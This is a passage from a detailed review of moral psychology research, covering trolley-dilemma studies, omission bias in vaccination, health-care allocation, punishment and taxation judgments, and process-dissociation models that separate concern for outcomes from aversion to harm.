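- 29% think that he must not throw it.

On these figures, no view has a majority, and the utilitarian view is as common as any other. The first experiment alone is weaker evidence than it appears. If opinion were evenly divided, a group of 50 would give 18 or fewer "required" answers about 3% of the time, which is the probability Sheskin and Baumard report. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction, as researchers more often do, raises this to 6.5%, just above the usual limit of 5%. But the second experiment also produced 36%, and the two groups together would be very unlikely to give this result if opinion were evenly divided. The margin of error for the combined figure is about 27% to 46%, so probably a sizable minority of such respondents think John must throw the switch.

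A strict utilitarian must also accept the one-for-one diversion, but only 25% of respondents did in the two experiments combined. Even if all of them thought the five-for-one diversion was required, at most about a quarter of respondents could have given the utilitarian answer to both questions. The true share is probably lower, since some of them may have answered carelessly.

Sheskin and Baumard used separate groups because earlier research had found that the order in which such cases are presented affects the answers of both ordinary people and professional philosophers. But people may also change their minds for good reasons when they compare cases. When Barak Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016) asked people to consider the switch and footbridge cases together, participants stopped distinguishing between intended and incidental deaths. They either favoured acting in both cases, as a utilitarian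 would, or rejected acting in both. So individuals who compare the cases may not endorse the pattern that researchers find across separate groups. Someone asked both whether John may throw the switch and whether he must might abandon the middle position, or hold it more firmly.

Kelman and Kreps (2014), in *Playing with Trolleys*, also presented the two cases together, and found that many people moved toward rejecting both sacrifices. People were less firm in believing that one may divert the trolley than in believing that one may not push. Kelman and Kreps's other results support Sheskin and Baumard's. Their respondents cared about the number of victims, unlike the philosopher John Taurek, who had argued that numbers are irrelevant. But they rarely thought that diverting the trolley was mandatory without qualification, and some of the facts that affected whether they thought it was even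 permitted were whether it would harm a relative or an identifiable person. They treated the rule against pushing as mandatory, even when following it was worse for their own relatives.

### People who hold the middle position

Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, avoided the problem of separate groups by asking each participant whether a sacrifice was permissible and whether it was required. Their cases included the footbridge and the story of a mother who must smother her crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group in hiding. They classed people who answered "yes" to both questions as strict utilitarians. A substantial share of participants were "minimalists", who thought the sacrifice permissible but not required. Royzman and colleagues also accounted for nihilism by asking whether the situation had any morally right or wrong answer.

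They mainly wanted to know who takes the middle position. They gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. If ordinary people were utilitarians whose gut feelings mislead them, those who resist tempting answers should be more likely to say that the sacrifice is required.

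That is not what happened. Gouiran and Cova (2024), in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, give the correlations from the two studies:

| Response pattern | Correlation with reflection score, first study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible but not required | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Permissible and required | −0.03 | −0.13 |

People who did well on the test were more likely to think the sacrifice optional, even after Royzman and colleagues controlled for age, sex, education, mood and the wish to make a good impression. High scorers were no more likely than others to give the strict utilitarian pattern or to be willing to carry out the sacrifice themselves. The correlation was modest, at 0.29, and accounts for only about 8% of the differences between people. Still, a researcher who asked only whether the sacrifice was permissible would have counted the minimalists as utilitarians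 and concluded that reflection makes people more utilitarian.

Gouiran and Cova extended this finding beyond stories about killing by reanalyzing data from Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa, who had asked people about acts such as lying and torture. Participants judged each act never permissible, permissible when it does more good than harm, or obligatory when it does more good than harm. People who gave the tempting wrong answers on the reflection test chose "never permissible" more often (*r* = 0.20) and "permissible" less often (*r* = −0.21). The number of "obligatory" answers was almost unrelated to reflection (*r* = −0.005).

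Attempts to repeat the finding in Turkey had mixed results. Aktas, Yilmaz and Bahçekapili (2017), in *Moral pluralism on the trolley tracks*, asked two groups of students and a group of people on the streets of Istanbul to rate on seven-point scales how permissible and how required a sacrifice was. They measured minimalism by subtracting the second rating from the first.

| Sample | Participants | Correlation between reflection and minimalism |
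|---|---|---|
| Students | 269 | 0.14 (not quite significant) |
| People in Istanbul | 246 | 0.23 |
| Students | 389 | 0.07 (not significant) |

None of the samples showed a link between reflection and utilitarianism, which was measured by adding the ratings of how permissible and how required a sacrifice was. This measure is rather crude, because someone who rates a sacrifice fully permissible but not at all required gets the same total, eight, as someone who gives both questions the middle rating.

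Aktas and colleagues also found that 58% of their first sample judged it wrong to divert the trolley in the switch case, so the American finding that most people accept the diversion may not hold for Turkish students. Of the 105 students who judged the diversion right, only 43 chose securing the well-being of the greatest number as their reason. Another 37 said that moral reasons had not played an important part in their judgment.

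Royzman and colleagues think that people who reflect more are drawn to the middle position because they keep more considerations in view, and so see that there is something to be said for either choice. Gouiran and Cova think that these people may also be more tolerant in general. To measure tolerance, Gouiran and Cova asked 455 Americans how wrong it was to commit each of ten minor misdeeds, such as leaving a dog's mess in a park. The more tolerant participants were more willing to accept sacrifices in standard dilemmas, which made them look more utilitarian (*r* = 0.20). They were also more willing to excuse people who refuse to help others at great cost to themselves, for example by buying a house instead of giving the money to charity. A utilitarian would condemn that refusal, so these answers made them look less utilitarian (*r* = −0.21).

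If tolerance explains both results, someone can call a sacrifice acceptable because she is slow to condemn anybody, without giving much thought to total welfare. Consistent with this, participants in one of the Turkish samples who thought a sacrifice permissible but not required were slightly less likely to agree that well-off people must give to poor children abroad or give up luxuries to protect the climate (*r* = −0.15).

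But tolerance is probably not the whole explanation. Gouiran and Cova asked a further 428 people whether each sacrifice was appropriate, whether it was the best option and whether it was a moral duty, and tolerance did not reliably predict any of the answers. Reflection had no consistent effect either. People were less likely to call the sacrifice a duty if they were better at judging logical arguments (*r* = −0.15) or scored higher on open-minded thinking (*r* = −0.16), but scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test made no significant difference.

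### What respondents mean by "required"

The difference between 70% and 36% in Sheskin and Baumard's first experiment comes from changing a single word, so it depends on how people understand "acceptable" and "required". The difference between 36% and 92% in the second is more reliable, because both groups answered the same question and only the side track changed.

Small changes in the wording of a moral question can have large effects on people's answers. In *Reasons-based moral judgment and the erotetic theory*, Koralus and Alfano (2016) presented the story of the crying baby to 812 people. They asked some whether it was morally obligatory for the mother to keep her hand over the baby's mouth or to remove it, and asked others which of the two options was impermissible. If she must do one or the other, an obligation to keep her hand there means that she may not remove it. Yet 74% said that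 keeping it there was obligatory, while only 53% said that removing it was impermissible. In a second experiment, they described the reasons for each option in different terms, and the figures were 70% and 57%.

The 74% is also about twice the share who said that John was required to throw the switch. The studies differ in several ways, so this doesn't refute Sheskin and Baumard. Koralus and Alfano put two options side by side and asked which one was obligatory, which suggests that one of them must be. They also listed reasons for each option. And in the usual version of the story, the soldiers would kill the baby along with everyone else, so smothering it reduces welfare far less than killing someone who would have lived. But Koralus and Alfano's results show that nobody should treat 36% as the fixed share of people who think saving more lives is required.

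People may also distinguish what someone is required to do from what it would be wrong not to do. In the first of four experiments in *Within your rights*, by Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, 311 people judged acts such as refusing to change seats so that newlyweds can sit together on a plane, or mowing the lawn early on a Sunday. On average, participants rated these acts as both morally bad and permissible. In later experiments, people's views about rights predicted whether they thought an act permissible, while their views about the character of the person who acted predicted whether they thought it wrong.

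Someone could take the same attitude to John, thinking it wrong of him to leave the switch alone but within his rights. She would then say that he is not required to throw the switch, and the 36% would underestimate how many people think he ought to. It's not clear how far this reading applies to matters of life and death, since an airline seat is a small thing and most people think they are entitled to keep theirs. John would presumably have the same right to stay out of it when the side track is empty, yet 92% said he was required to act in that case.

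### Utilitarian replies

The one-for-one results are the easiest for utilitarians to explain. Throwing the switch brings small harms and risks not mentioned in the story, such as John's distress or the chance of a mistake. Let *k* be their total, measured in lives. With one person on each track, throwing the switch saves one life at a loss of 1 + *k*, so it is wrong if *k* is above zero. With five people ahead and one on the side track, it saves five lives for the same loss, so it is required as long as *k* is less than four. Utilitarians can add this small tie-breaker without changing their theory, but it can't explain why someone would think the five-for-one diversion is acceptable but not required, because that would take a *k* of exactly four.

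Scalar utilitarians take up Mill's idea of degrees of rightness. They rank acts from better to worse and give up requirement. They can say that throwing the switch is the much better choice and still deny that John is required to do it. But they should deny this just as firmly when the side track is empty, and in that case almost all of Sheskin and Baumard's respondents thought he was required to act. Perhaps people use "required" loosely, for acts that are much better than the alternative. If so, saving a net five lives instead of four would have to raise agreement from 36% to 92%. An experimenter could test this by putting ten people on the main track and one on the side track. Throwing the switch would then save a net nine lives, so people who use the word this way should call it required at least as often as when five people are in danger and the side track is empty.

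Other utilitarians, called satisficers, require only a good enough outcome. On this view, John may leave the switch alone if an outcome with four extra deaths is still good enough. The table shows how many more people die under each choice than under the best available one. It counts "required to throw the switch" as "forbidden to leave it alone". In both the one-for-one and five-for-one cases, two groups answered the same question, and the table combines their answers.

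| What John does | Extra deaths | Respondents who forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Lets five die when the side track is empty | 5 | 92% |
| Lets five die to avoid killing one | 4 | 36% |
| Kills five to avoid letting one die | 4 | 82% |
| Kills one to avoid letting one die | 0 | 75% |

Someone who considered only the number of extra deaths would judge letting five die to avoid killing one the same as killing five to avoid letting one die, and would object least to killing one to save one. Respondents judged the first two cases differently, and killing one to save one was not what they objected to least. A satisficer also cannot explain the one-for-one result by saying that John's distress or a small risk of error breaks the tie, because someone who tolerates a loss of four lives can hardly forbid an act for such minor reasons.

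Another way to relax the theory is to limit how much people must sacrifice to do what is best. This fits some attitudes outside the trolley cases. Caviola and Greene report that people think it is nice, but not required, to give substantial resources to help others far away, which is an obvious sacrifice. John's burden would be the horror of having killed someone. This could explain why he may leave the switch alone, and why he has no such excuse for diverting the trolley toward five people. But sparing himself is a reason to leave the switch alone only if he expects to feel worse after killing one person than after letting five die. The explanation therefore works only if people mind killing more than letting die, which is the attitude that utilitarians were trying to explain away. It also implies that John may divert the trolley from one person to another if he is prepared to live with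 having done so, and most respondents disagreed.

Utilitarians can explain these results better if "required" means that John would deserve blame for not acting. Mill thought that calling an act wrong implies that the person deserves some kind of punishment, if only from his own conscience. For a utilitarian, blame is worthwhile when it leads to better behaviour. Blaming a man who couldn't be bothered to save five people when it required no sacrifice would probably do some good, while blaming one who could not bring himself to kill might do very little. This accounts for both the 92% and the 36%. A utilitarian might also blame John for swapping one victim for another, because a man who decides for no good reason who will die is dangerous.

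This reply is consistent with all five experiments, but it weakens the case that people are utilitarians. If "required" is about blame, "acceptable" presumably is too. If so, the 70% who accepted the diversion said only that they wouldn't blame John for it, and someone who cares nothing for total welfare could say the same. To test the idea, researchers could ask the same people what John ought to do and whether he would deserve blame for failing to do it. If people are utilitarians who take "required" to be about blame, most should say that he ought to throw the switch and that they wouldn't blame him if he didn't.

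## Judgments about health care, punishment, income and vaccination

Psychologists have also asked people to judge cases involving vaccines, organ transplants, fines and taxes. A utilitarian can often work out the best answer from the figures given, and the choices resemble ones that parents, judges and voters face. Jonathan Baron, who ran many of the experiments, treats utilitarianism as the standard of good judgment and looks for systematic departures from it.

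### Vaccination and omission bias

In one experiment in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 2012; first published in 1990), participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children, and participants gave the highest death rate at which they would still vaccinate. To minimise the child's risk, they should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, report that most answers were well below 9. The average among these reluctant participants was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

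Someone who sets her limit at 5 treats one death from the vaccine as equal to two deaths from flu. She would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, and in a population of a million that refusal would mean 400 extra deaths. People showed the same reluctance when they imagined making policy for large numbers of children. Some participants explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine, but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths from failing to vaccinate.

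The parent's refusal to vaccinate is harder to defend as a moral principle than the refusal to push a man off a footbridge. The same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the disease, and is more likely to die if the parent refuses, so vaccinating doesn't require sacrificing one child for others. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, argues that a child in this position would want other people to follow a rule that leads to vaccination. When he put this kind of argument to participants, their reluctance to vaccinate largely disappeared.

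The policy maker's case is different, because the vaccine may kill children who would have survived the epidemic. Participants were much less reluctant when told that the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the flu. Baron and Ritov explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If people think of vaccine deaths and flu deaths as separate quantities, the extra vaccine deaths are a loss that outweighs the gain of fewer flu deaths. But if the children killed by the vaccine would have died anyway, there is only one total to consider. Someone who believes in rights would expect the same result, though, since in the revised story no child dies for another's benefit. Loss aversion also can't explain why some people accepted no risk at all, unless they gave no weight to the lives saved.

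In *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* (2025), Baron describes an experiment in which the deaths under vaccination came either from side effects or from the vaccine failing to prevent the disease. Participants were much more reluctant to vaccinate when the deaths came from side effects. Vaccinating is an action in both versions, so they weren't objecting simply to taking action.

It is less certain whether any of this affects real vaccination. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Parents who showed omission bias were more likely to resist vaccination. But readers of such a magazine are unusual, and parents who had already refused the vaccine may have answered the hypothetical questions in a way that justified their decision. Connolly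 and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the research shows a bias toward omission at all. One difficulty is that a participant who answers "5" may be allowing for error in the experimenter's figures, as a sensible parent might with a new vaccine.

Omission bias is also far from universal. In the story of the tennis player and the allergic opponent, from *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991), ten of the 33 participants thought it worse to recommend the harmful food than to keep quiet while the opponent chose it. The average therefore shows a bias, but the other 23 participants made no distinction. *Do no harm* (Baron, 1996) reports that the share of people who show the bias ranges from zero to over 90%, depending on the story. It was over 90% in a story in which three prisoners die unless someone shoots a fourth.

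### Lives saved and equal treatment in health care

In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts on medical decisions to choose between two ways of screening for colon cancer. The budget would pay for either a cheap test for everyone, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half the population, which would save 1,100. Of the prospective jurors, 56% chose the cheap test, as did 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the experts.

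Most participants justified their choice by appealing to equity. A few said that testing only half the population wasn't politically feasible, or that 100 lives were too small a gain. A utilitarian could accept the first of these reasons if political opposition would make the plan collapse. The appeal to equity is more puzzling than it looks, because choosing who gets the better test by lottery would give everyone an equal and higher chance of being saved. In a population of a million, each person's chance before the draw would be 0.11%, compared with 0.10% if everyone got the cheap test.

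In a later study, Ubel, Baron and colleagues (2000) found that the cheap test became less popular when the budget couldn't cover everyone with that test either. People who value equal access as such should also want to test more people when neither test can reach everyone. The result suggests that many who favored the cheap test were attracted by the idea of leaving nobody out.

Decisions about transplants show a similar preference. *Are Moral Judgments Rational?* describes a problem in which 200 patients need livers and only 100 livers are available. Half of the patients have a 70% chance of surviving after a transplant, and the other half have a 30% chance. The expected number of survivors depends on how the livers are divided:

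| Livers for the 70% group | Livers for the 30% group | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 70 |
| 75 | 25 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only a minority of participants gave all the livers to the group with better chances, and many divided them equally, which would mean 20 more deaths. Baron objects that the grouping of patients is arbitrary, and that other groups will get nothing whatever the decision. A defender of equal division could answer that the patients with a 30% chance have done nothing to deserve losing all hope of a transplant. That is a reason to give them some chance, perhaps through a weighted lottery, but not to make the shares equal.

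People also care whether health gains go to the rich or the poor. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2017) asked members of the public to weigh total health against equality of health. The median answers implied that a health gain for the poorest fifth of the population is worth six to seven times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. A utilitarian might give the poor some priority because illness can make them lose their livelihood, but such side effects would have to be very large to justify a weight of six.

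### Punishment and compensation

Utilitarians justify punishment by the harm it prevents, mostly through deterrence. They therefore want heavier penalties for offences that are hard to detect. If a company saves £1,000 by dumping waste and the authorities catch half of all offenders, the fine has to exceed £2,000 to make dumping unprofitable. If they catch one offender in fifty, it has to exceed £50,000. Someone who punishes according to what offenders deserve would see no reason to set different fines, since the offence is the same in both cases.

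In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) varied features of crimes to see which ones affected the sentences ordinary people chose. Sentences depended on how serious the offence was and how much the offender was to blame. The chance of detection and the frequency of the offence, which matter for deterrence, had little effect. In one of the three studies, participants said they strongly supported deterrence as a reason for punishment, yet they still sentenced according to desert. People's stated theories of punishment are therefore poor evidence of how they decide on sentences.

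Baron and Ritov obtained similar results for companies whose vaccines or birth-control pills had injured someone, although the companies had not been clearly negligent. In one version, a higher penalty would lead companies to make safer products, while in another it would make the company stop producing the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most participants, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both versions. People also penalised a company when the penalty was secret, an insurer would pay it, the company was about to close, and they had been told that the amount would not affect anyone's future behaviour.

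A utilitarian could defend a general practice of punishing people as they deserve, because officials who may punish whenever it seems useful will sometimes abuse that power. This defence works better for criminal courts than for the story about the drug company. Participants who read that story knew that a higher penalty would deprive patients of the safest product, but they didn't reduce the penalty.

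People also let blame affect compensation when nobody will be punished. For example, they awarded more money, paid by a third party, to someone blinded because a restaurant broke sanitary rules than to someone blinded by a mosquito bite. In such studies the victims didn't know the cause of the injury, so it couldn't have made them more upset. Baron suggests that people are extending a rule that makes sense when the person who caused the injury pays for it, since the payment then both punishes the offender and helps the victim.

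### Incomes and taxes

In *Judgments of Social Justice*, Mitchell, Tetlock and colleagues (1993) asked people to compare the fairness of imaginary societies, and found that people compromised between equality and efficiency. Such results are only weak evidence against utilitarianism, since a utilitarian may also favour more equal incomes. A better test is a case where people reject a change although they agree that it would do more good than harm.

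In *Blind justice*, Baron (1995) asked participants to imagine that they were the benevolent dictator of an island with equal numbers of bean growers and wheat growers. The island's only trading partner had made a final offer that would raise one group's income and lower the other's. Most participants refused any offer that took more than a small amount from one group, even if the other would gain far more. They refused even when the group that would lose already had the higher income, so they weren't protecting the poor. The same people judged that the loss would affect the losers less than the gain would affect the winners.

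Another study in the series concerned a vaccine that would greatly reduce deaths in one group but slightly increase them in another group of the same size. No test could show who belonged to which group. Many participants wouldn't recommend the vaccine. They were more favourable when it helped both groups equally, although the overall reduction in deaths was the same. Given what anyone could know, each person's risk of death fell by the same amount in both versions. People who reject the first vaccine to protect the group it harms therefore leave everyone at higher risk.

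Baron and Jurney (1993) asked people directly about the good and harm that several reforms would do. One was a 100% tax on petrol to reduce global warming. Only 39% said they would vote for it, but 48% of those who would vote against it thought that it would do more good than harm. If everyone else would have voted against the tax, about 29% of all participants rejected a reform that they themselves considered beneficial. Most people in this group gave more than one reason:

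- 85% said that the tax was unfair.
- 75% said that it would harm some people.
- 35% said that it would take away a choice people ought to have.

This design avoids a common weakness of the trolley studies, in which people may doubt that the sacrifice would work. The participants estimated the consequences themselves and then voted against the option they had judged better. A vote can also express self-interest, since a driver may admit that a tax is good for the world but not want to pay it. But self-interest would not explain why so many people appealed to fairness, unless they were disguising their motives. Baron also looked for the indirect utilitarian argument that restricting one freedom might lead to the loss of others, but no participant made it.

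Some judgments about taxes are inconsistent whatever moral theory is right. McCaffery and Baron (2004) described a tax system in two ways, with each family paying the same tax under both. In one, childless couples paid a surcharge of $1,000 on a low income or $3,000 on a high income. In the other, couples with two children received a bonus of the same amounts. Most participants thought the surcharge was too high for the poor and too low for the rich, but the bonus was too low for the poor and too high for the rich. The surcharge answers imply that having children should make less difference to a poor couple's tax, while the bonus answers imply that it should make more.

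### Baron's and Sunstein's account

Baron and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attribute many of these judgments to heuristics, simple rules that usually give good results but sometimes fail. For example, a rule against causing harm works well when someone is tempted to hit his brother, but less well when a health official must decide whether to approve a vaccine that saves many more people than it kills.

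In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), Sunstein describes research on air bags by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two equally priced cars. With the first car's air bag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second car's air bag, the driver had a 1% chance of dying from the impact, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the air bag itself. Most participants chose the first car, although its total risk was nearly twice as high. When the researchers offered a choice between risks of 2% and 1.01% without mentioning deaths caused by the air bag, people chose the lower risk, so they had no trouble with the arithmetic.

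Sunstein suggests that people are applying a rule against betrayal. It is usually wise to avoid anyone who harms the people he is supposed to protect, because he may do it again. An air bag has no intentions, and its rate of failure is already included in the figures, so refusing it only makes the driver less safe. The example suits Sunstein's account because only the driver's own life is at stake, which makes it hard to find a competing moral consideration. For the same reason, the example is weak evidence that people go wrong when they refuse to sacrifice someone else.

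Baron compares such mistakes with errors in school geometry. Children who learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height sometimes apply the formula to shapes for which it doesn't work, because they never understood why it works for parallelograms. Similarly, a parent who tells a child not to hurt people is probably responding to something the child has just done, without considering how the rule applies to vaccines or trade agreements. The child grows up attached to the rule without knowing its purpose. But Baron says he knows of no deep theory of where moral rules come from, and the experiments he describes test adults' judgments, not how people acquire moral rules.

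If people follow rules to promote welfare, they should make an exception once they see that a rule is doing more harm than good, and some do. In the vaccine study, the argument about what the child herself would want persuaded most of the reluctant participants. Many people also say that they would never violate a "protected value", such as a ban on the genetic engineering of humans, however great the benefit, but most of them admit exceptions when they think hard about possible cases.

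Other people keep to the rule. The voters who rejected the petrol tax had already judged that it would do more good than harm, and the imaginary dictators knew that the winners would gain more than the losers lost. Some of these people might be following a rule for the reason Mill gave, that individuals are poor judges of when to break it. Baron and Leshner (2000) offered participants this explanation, among others, for their opposition to acts such as cutting down an old-growth forest. Participants chose it in only 9% of responses, agreeing that good exceptions exist but people can't recognise them reliably. In 38% of responses, they said that no situation could make the act acceptable.

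Baron accepts that some moral heuristics have become rules that people knowingly apply and believe to be right. His account therefore no longer implies that people are trying to maximise welfare. It consists only of a claim about how the rules arose and a judgment that people would do better to follow utilitarianism.

### Holyoak and Powell's reply

Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell reject this approach in *Deontological Coherence* (2016). Psychologists can call an answer about probability mistaken because they agree on the mathematics, but nobody has established a moral theory that could serve as a similar standard. Holyoak and Powell argue that people reason about duties and rights much as they reason about rules and permissions in everyday life, rather than through a collection of separate biases. In their view, when duties or rights conflict, people look for the verdict that best fits their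 other beliefs about the case.

Several of the findings above fit this view. If someone has a right not to be harmed, everyone else has a duty not to harm him, whereas a duty to help often falls only on certain people. That would explain why people condemn some omissions and excuse others. Baron reports that participants thought it worse to keep quiet about a car's fault when selling it to a friend than to a stranger, but thought lying about the fault almost equally bad in both cases. He also found no omission bias in a story about someone who plans a crime with another person and then fails to prevent it. Holyoak and Powell would expect this, because someone who helped plan a crime plausibly has a duty to stop it. People who believe that wrongdoers owe their victims a debt also have a reason to let blame affect compensation.

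The vaccine and tax results fit Holyoak and Powell's account less well. Parents have a duty to protect their children, so it isn't clear why duty would lead them to leave a child at greater risk. People who change their minds about a tax when someone calls it a bonus instead of a surcharge aren't applying a coherent set of rights. Holyoak and Powell could say that people seek coherence without always achieving it, but then they need to predict when people will fail. Otherwise, they could explain almost any judgment by finding a suitable duty after the fact.

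Unlike a list of biases, their account predicts that people who settle a hard case by making their beliefs fit together will also change how they see the considerations that led to their verdict. In earlier research on legal disputes, Holyoak and Dan Simon found that participants who had been divided about several ambiguous points in a lawsuit came to see most of them as favouring the side they chose. This supports the idea that people seek coherence, but it doesn't show that they arrive at sound principles, because someone who interprets the facts to suit a verdict may become more confident in a mistake.

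Baron replies to the objection against judging people by a utilitarian standard that even those who reject utilitarianism should want to know how much good they give up by following their principles. If voters regularly turn down reforms that would do more good than harm, the world will be worse in ways that they would regret. Holyoak and Powell can accept this, since anyone who respects rights must sometimes give up a better outcome. Their objection has more force against calling the petrol-tax voters biased than against calling the tax-framing answers mistaken, because people in the tax-framing study contradicted themselves.

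### Judging policies alone or side by side

Baron's account and Holyoak and Powell's both imply that people have fairly stable commitments. Daniel Bartels found that how a question is asked can change how much those commitments matter. His studies in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* drew on an earlier problem in which opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two downstream. Some people refuse to open the dam, and a few would not kill even one species to save all 20.

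Bartels asked people how much they approved of decisions like these. When participants judged a policy on its own, their approval of doing harm depended on whether they endorsed a moral rule against it and on how much they relied on intuition. When they compared a policy that did harm with one that allowed greater harm, the distinction between doing and allowing no longer affected their judgments.

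One explanation is that people care about outcomes in both formats but find them hard to assess in isolation. It is hard to say how bad losing two species is, but easy to see that it is better than losing 20. The side-by-side format also makes it obvious that one policy causes harm and the other allows it, so participants who thought this difference important should have had a good opportunity to act on it. The result is therefore some evidence that people care more about outcomes than their separate judgments suggest.

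But the format may also have changed which question participants answered. Someone who rates a single policy is likely to ask whether the act is acceptable, whereas someone who sees two policies is likely to ask which is better. A deontologist can consistently think that losing two species is the better outcome and that killing them is still wrong. Participants may also have noticed that the two policies differed in a number and assumed the researcher wanted them to use it.

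Comparing options directly does not always lead people to favour the better outcome. Participants in Ritov and Baron's experiment had to compare the risk from flu with the risk from the vaccine to answer, and most still demanded that the vaccine be much safer than the flu. The petrol-tax voters had also compared the tax with doing nothing. Kelman and Kreps's respondents often became less utilitarian when they compared the switch and footbridge cases. It may matter that Bartels asked about resources such as fish, since people may be more willing to trade one species for another than one child for another.

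In his dissertation, *Accounting for Some of the Flexiblity of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels (2007) argues that people can care a great deal about both rules and consequences, and that the context can lead them to give more weight to either. He does not conclude that people are utilitarians underneath. One of the 2008 studies fits his argument. Bartels took 14 dilemmas in which six people would die unless someone harmed one, and wrote two new versions of each, one that described the harmful act more vividly and one that raised the number of people in danger to 20. Judgments depended on whether a dilemma drew attention to the rule or to the consequences. They would have been the same in all three versions if people were strict utilitarians, who would always accept the sacrifice, or strict followers of rules, who would always refuse it.

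To find out which judgments people stand by, researchers could ask the same participants to rate the policies separately and then together, show them any conflict, and let them revise either set of answers. They could also vary the numbers when participants rate the policies together. If the distinction between doing and allowing matters only when the two policies cause equal harm, people are using it to break ties. If they still prefer to allow harm when doing harm would save one extra species, but not when it would save ten, they are giving the distinction a measurable weight.

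## Statistical models that separate concern for outcomes from respect for rules

Bartels argued that people can care about both rules and consequences, but a yes-or-no answer to a sacrificial dilemma doesn't show how much someone cares about each. Someone who becomes less reluctant to harm people will score as more utilitarian, even if they care no more about outcomes than before.

People with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, may accept more sacrifices because they are less averse to killing. Researchers can test this by adding dilemmas in which the sacrifice does more harm than good. Someone who cares about outcomes will reject those sacrifices, while someone who simply doesn't mind killing has less reason to.

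### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, turned this comparison into a measure using process dissociation, a procedure from memory research. Participants judged ten pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a young mother carrying a child falls in front of a car, and the driver can miss them only by swerving into an old lady in one version or a group of children in the other. Swerving harms someone in both versions, but it reduces the total harm only in the first.

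Let *A* be the share of dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm when it doesn't pay, and *B* the share in which she rejects it when it does. The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability *U*, outcomes settle the matter. She accepts the harm if it pays and rejects it if it doesn't.
2. If outcomes don't settle it, then with probability *D* she rejects the harm whatever it would achieve.
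3. Otherwise, she accepts the harm whatever it would achieve.

When the harm doesn't lead to a better overall outcome, she can reject it at step 1 or step 2, so *A* = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. When it does, she can reject it only at step 2, so *B* = (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U* = *A* − *B*, and the second equation then gives *D* = *B* / (1 − *U*).

Suppose Anna rejects 90% of the harms that don't improve the overall outcome and 55% of those that do. Her *U* is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, and her *D* is 0.55 / 0.65, or about 0.85. On this model, 35% of her answers depend on the outcome, 55% reject harm regardless, and 10% accept it regardless. The table compares her with two other imaginary people.

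| | *A* | *B* | Sacrifices accepted when they pay | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.55 | 45% | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Carl | 0.40 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A standard trolley study would rank Carl as the most utilitarian of the three, but outcomes affect his answers least. Ben looks much more utilitarian than Anna only because he objects less to harm.

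Anna's *D* of 0.85 is a share of only the answers that outcomes left unsettled, so it and her *U* of 0.35 needn't add up to one, and they don't mean that she is 85% deontological and 35% utilitarian. The figures also depend on the order the model assumes. If it put the rejection of harm first and let outcomes matter only afterwards, the same answers would give a *D* of 0.55 and a *U* of 0.35 / 0.45, or about 0.78. Her higher *D* therefore doesn't show that she cares more about avoiding harm than about outcomes. The estimates are more useful for comparing people, or comparing the same people's answers to different stories.

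Such comparisons help explain the psychopathy result. Conway's *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* reports that people with more antisocial traits accepted more sacrifices because their *D* was lower, not because their *U* was higher. Conway and Gawronski found that people who cared more about being moral scored higher on both measures. The usual score did not show this, because a higher *U* makes someone accept more sacrifices and a higher *D* makes her accept fewer. In *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski (2015) found that women had a clearly higher *D* than men (*d* = 0.57), while men's *U* was only slightly higher than women's (*d* = 0.10).

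*D* also depends on who the victim is, although the name "deontology parameter" suggests a commitment to rules. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* (Conway, Dawtry and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 192 people read stories such as one where a firefighter can save five people from a burning building by trapping one. When the victim had put the others in danger, for example by starting the fire for fun, participants' *D* was about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower, but their *U* didn't reliably change. They may have thought that the guilty had lost some of their right to protection, or they may just have felt less sorry for them.

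The formula used earlier for the trolley cases gave each life saved the same weight whether the victim's death was a means or a side effect. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* tested this assumption with process dissociation in three experiments and found that the weight differed. In the largest experiment, when the agent used no personal force, *U* was 0.50 for deaths that were side effects and 0.25 for deaths that were means, while *D* was 0.42 for side effects and 0.56 for means. People apparently object more to using someone's death as a means and also respond less to the benefit. However, the means and side-effect dilemmas were different stories, so something else about them may explain part of the gap. The comparison for personal force was better matched, because the researchers wrote versions of the same stories with and without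 it. When the death was a means, force raised *D* from 0.56 to 0.76 and left *U* at 0.25.

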